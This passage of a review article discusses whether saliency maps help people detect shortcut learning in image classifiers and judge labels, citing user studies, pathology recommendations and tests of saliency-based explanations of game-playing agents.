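| No fault | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Relied on the background | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Trained on some wrong labels | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Participants firmly rejected the model trained on wrong labels, but mostly because they could see that its predictions were wrong. The maps could hardly have helped them, because a separate test found that correct and wrong labels led to very similar maps. The researchers trained one network on a correctly labelled picture and another on the same picture with the wrong label, and the two networks' maps of that picture had a structural similarity (SSIM) between 0.73 and 0.99.

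The model that relied on the background is a better test, because saliency maps can show that fault. The researchers demonstrated this on a network trained with every bird in front of sky and every dog in front of bamboo. The network could tell sky from bamboo with 97% accuracy in pictures without an animal, and its maps highlighted the background. In the user study, most participants said the faulty model's maps had not highlighted the part they expected, yet some still recommended the model.

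Adebayo and colleagues conclude that people failed to identify defective models using the maps. This seems a little harsh, since with two of the three methods the median rating was two points lower for the background model than for the sound one. But participants also saw the models' predictions, so it is unclear how much of the drop the maps caused. The researchers add that people may rely less on predictions in tasks where they can't judge the labels themselves.

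### Shortcuts that users do not suspect

A map may be easier to interpret for someone who already knows what to look for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, recruited 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model. They warned one group about possible spurious features and told the other group nothing. Some participants saw SmoothGrad maps and others saw only the predictions. The remaining participants saw either the training images that had most influenced the prediction or the results of TCAV, which measures how strongly a class depends on a concept that the user defines. The median ratings, on the same scale as before, were:

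| What participants saw | Sound model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Without a warning, people who saw only predictions rated the faulty model as highly as the sound one, while those with SmoothGrad maps rated it one point lower. The maps seem to have made people more doubtful, but their rating of 3 was the middle of the scale, not a rejection. The warning didn't lower the median any further. Only participants with both a warning and TCAV rejected the faulty model. Users can test a suspicion with TCAV, but they have to supply the concept first.

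The researchers also compared the maps by computer. They added a text tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to one class of hand X-rays, knee X-rays or dog photographs. They counted a model as faulty if adding the same feature to images from other classes made it assign more than 85% of them to that class, and as sound if it did so for fewer than 10%.

When the tag was in the picture, the maps of both faulty and sound models highlighted it. For the dog photographs, the researchers compared each gradient map with an ideal one that highlighted only the tag. The average structural similarity (SSIM) was 0.71 for the faulty model and 0.76 for the sound one, so a highlighted tag did not prove that the model relied on it. None of the methods reliably revealed a model's dependence on the blur.

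Adebayo and colleagues also compared the two models' maps for pictures without the planted feature, since a user who doesn't know about the shortcut may only look at such pictures. For the hand X-rays, the gradient maps had an SSIM of 0.37. They conclude that these maps would not reveal the fault, but 0.37 means weak similarity on their scale, so the maps did differ. However, a user usually has no sound model to compare with, and the maps of two sound models might differ just as much.

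Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, criticise these measures. They found that heat maps of pure noise scored 0.965 on the measure for known shortcuts, close to the perfect score of 1.000. As an alternative, they trained a classifier to predict from a heat map whether the model behind it used a shortcut. For each of three planted features, they trained 100 models that used it and 100 that didn't, on simple pictures of shapes, and set aside 30 from each group to test the classifier.

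The classifier was right 80% of the time when the planted feature was a small square in the corner, 83% when it was a stripe and 72% when it was noise over the whole image, compared with 50% for guessing. It did even better, at 84% to 90%, on pictures from the affected class that lacked the planted feature. A heat map can therefore contain traces of a shortcut even when the planted feature is missing from the picture.

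Cardozo and colleagues conclude that saliency maps often contain information about a model's shortcuts, but that people can't see this information in the maps. That is plausible, but they trained their classifier on 70 models with the same shortcut it was meant to detect, and someone looking for an unknown shortcut has no such examples.

The horse classifier's shortcut was easier to find because it was common in ordinary pictures. If a fifth of horse pictures have a tag, someone who looks at the maps for ten random horse pictures has an 89% chance of seeing at least one tag. The chance is only 1% for a shortcut that appears in one picture in a thousand.

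### Do maps improve decisions about single images?

Users may also want to know whether to accept a particular label. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, asked 320 people without special expertise to judge whether a network's labels were correct. Everyone saw the image, the label and the network's confidence. Some saw only these, while others also saw one of the following:

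- a Grad-CAM map
- an Extremal Perturbation map, which searches for small regions that keep the class score high
- a map from a separate program that highlights the most prominent object and knows nothing about the classifier
- the three most similar training images from the predicted class

The researchers had also planned to test gradient maps, Integrated Gradients and SHAP, but dropped them after a pilot study because the maps were too noisy to be useful. This is the average accuracy of each group:

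| Shown with the label and confidence | ImageNet | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal Perturbation | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Prominent object | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Similar training images | 76.1% | 57.2% |

Two thirds of these images had wrong labels, half of them because the researchers had altered the image to fool the network. The maps appeared more useful for unaltered ImageNet photographs with a realistic mix of right and wrong labels. Automatically accepting every label above a certain confidence was right 80.8% of the time. People who saw the confidence were right 84.8% of the time, and a heat map added roughly two to four points. But the prominent-object map also helped, even though it contains no information about the classifier. At least part of the gain must therefore have another cause, such as drawing people's attention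 to the object or making them more willing to reject labels.

On unaltered dog pictures, people with heat maps did worse than the automatic rule. The maps often highlighted a large part of the dog's body without showing what distinguished one breed from another. A Grad-CAM map can correctly show that the network used the dog's head without helping someone who doesn't know the breed. On the altered dog pictures, seeing any explanation tended to make people agree with the wrong label.

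Nguyen and colleagues also repeated the ImageNet test with 11 machine learning researchers. The five who used Grad-CAM were right 68.0% of the time, compared with 76.7% for the six who saw similar training images. The groups are too small for this result to be strong evidence on its own, but it agrees with the larger study.

Maps that located the object more accurately were not much more helpful to people. For Grad-CAM on ImageNet, the correlations between users' accuracy and three standard location scores, including the Pointing Game, were between 0.15 and 0.22. In the other cases they were close to zero. Researchers therefore can't assume that a method with a high location score will help users.

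Results from other tasks are mixed. Nguyen and colleagues cite studies in which attributions helped people detect fake reviews and predict low blood oxygen from medical records. They also cite Bansal and colleagues, who found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI system's answer whether or not it was right. Similarly, the students in the 2026 study of adversarially trained networks placed more trust in the networks with clearer maps, although those networks were less accurate.

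### What the 2026 pathology recommendations advise

Many research groups now train networks to classify scanned microscope slides of tissue. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology*, Innani, You and colleagues (2026) reviewed more than 100 studies of explanation methods for this work. They consider heat maps useful for exploration and debugging but insufficient for clinical use or regulatory approval.

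They recommend Grad-CAM and similar methods as a first check that the model is responding to tissue and not to pen marks or folds in the sample. They advise changing a highlighted region and running the model again before claiming that the region caused the prediction. The change should look realistic, such as blurring the region or filling it with neighbouring tissue, because a black square resembles nothing on a real slide.

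Innani and colleagues' other main recommendation is to report at least one gradient-based method together with one that alters the input, and to describe any disagreement. They regard agreement as stronger evidence, and think a pathologist should look again when the methods disagree. This is sensible, though two methods can agree and both be wrong. For example, the altered images might confuse the network in the same places that have large gradients.

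They also recommend comparing the maps with regions that experts have marked. This comparison can't distinguish a bad map from a bad model. DeGrave and colleagues' maps would have scored badly against a radiologist's markings whenever they highlighted the shoulders, but the edited X-rays showed that the shoulders did affect the network. Conversely, *AttributionLab* (2023) warns of confirmation bias when a map highlights the object that a person would use.

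Innani and colleagues think explanations of medical AI matter most in high-stakes decisions and while a system is still new. They don't think every system needs them, and cite a panel of 37 experts that considered accuracy and performance on new data essential for AI-based cancer tests but only recommended explainability.

### Stories about game-playing agents

Researchers also use saliency maps to explain how networks play video games. In Breakout, the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. Good players dig a tunnel through the wall so the ball bounces around behind it. Lapuschkin and colleagues found that, as a network learned the game, its relevance maps became brighter at the tunnel. They took this as a sign that the network was learning to dig tunnels on purpose. Its gradient maps never highlighted the tunnel, and were brightest near the ball instead of on it.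 Gradient maps measure sensitivity, so this is the expected result if moving the ball to those nearby spots would change the network's output most.

Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, looked at how often researchers test such stories. They found 46 claims about game-playing agents in 11 papers that used saliency maps as evidence. Forty of the claims offered an explanation of the agent's behaviour, but only three came with further experimental evidence, and for one of those the evidence was more saliency maps. Some claims were impossible to test, such as the claim that an agent had "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy.

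They then tested three explanations of their own, using versions of the games in which they could move objects and change the score. The maps for their Breakout agent highlighted the tunnel, which suggested that the agent had learned to aim at tunnels. If so, they reasoned, the tunnel should stay bright wherever it is. But when they shifted or mirrored the bricks, the brightness changed, even when they moved the ball and paddle to match.

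This is evidence against the agent recognising tunnels in general, but it could still have learned to aim at a tunnel in one particular place. Checking where the agent sent the ball after the tunnel moved would have been a more direct test, since the brightness of a map is only indirect evidence of what an agent is trying to do.

The other two stories came from Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man. The maps often highlighted the score display, so Atrey and colleagues changed the number shown on the screen, for example by fixing it or making it count down. Every change affected how many points the agent earned, usually because it died early. The maps correctly showed that the display mattered, but its brightness on the maps stayed much the same across these changes, so it gave little indication of how the agent would behave.

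The last explanation was that the agent attends to nearby enemies, because enemies seemed to get brighter in the saliency maps as they approached. But when the researchers moved enemies closer or further away, distance and brightness were almost uncorrelated, with correlations between −0.06 and 0.04.

### Appearance and usefulness

In *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*, Chaszczewicz (2023) argues that researchers developed the main saliency methods by making the maps look clearer, without showing that the maps helped with any practical task. Smilkov and colleagues, for instance, judged SmoothGrad by eye, although even maps from untrained networks can look convincing. Chaszczewicz adds that a better numerical score would not be enough, because people would still draw their own conclusions from the picture.

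A more basic objection is that even an accurate map may not be worth having. It describes one input, so it is little help in predicting how the model will behave on very different ones. An engineer may learn as much by looking through test images and noting what the model gets right and wrong. The study by Nguyen and colleagues gives this some support, since on ImageNet similar training images helped people more than heat maps did.

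The horse classifier shows why test results are not always enough to find a model's mistakes. The test pictures had the same tags as the training pictures, so the model got them right, and a list of its errors would not have pointed to the tag. Someone comparing the pictures might have noticed the tag, but nobody reported doing so in almost ten years. The map gave the researchers a specific place to look in the pictures.

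Atrey and colleagues suggest treating maps as a source of hypotheses. They recommend writing down what is highlighted, what the agent is thought to have learned and how it should therefore behave, and then changing the game to see whether it does. If the researcher runs this experiment, a misleading map leads to only one unnecessary test. The same approach worked for the horse pictures and the X-rays, where the edits would have exposed a false lead. But it doesn't help with shortcuts that the map fails to show. A user who sees nothing suspicious has nothing to test, and may wrongly take the map as a sign that the model is sound.
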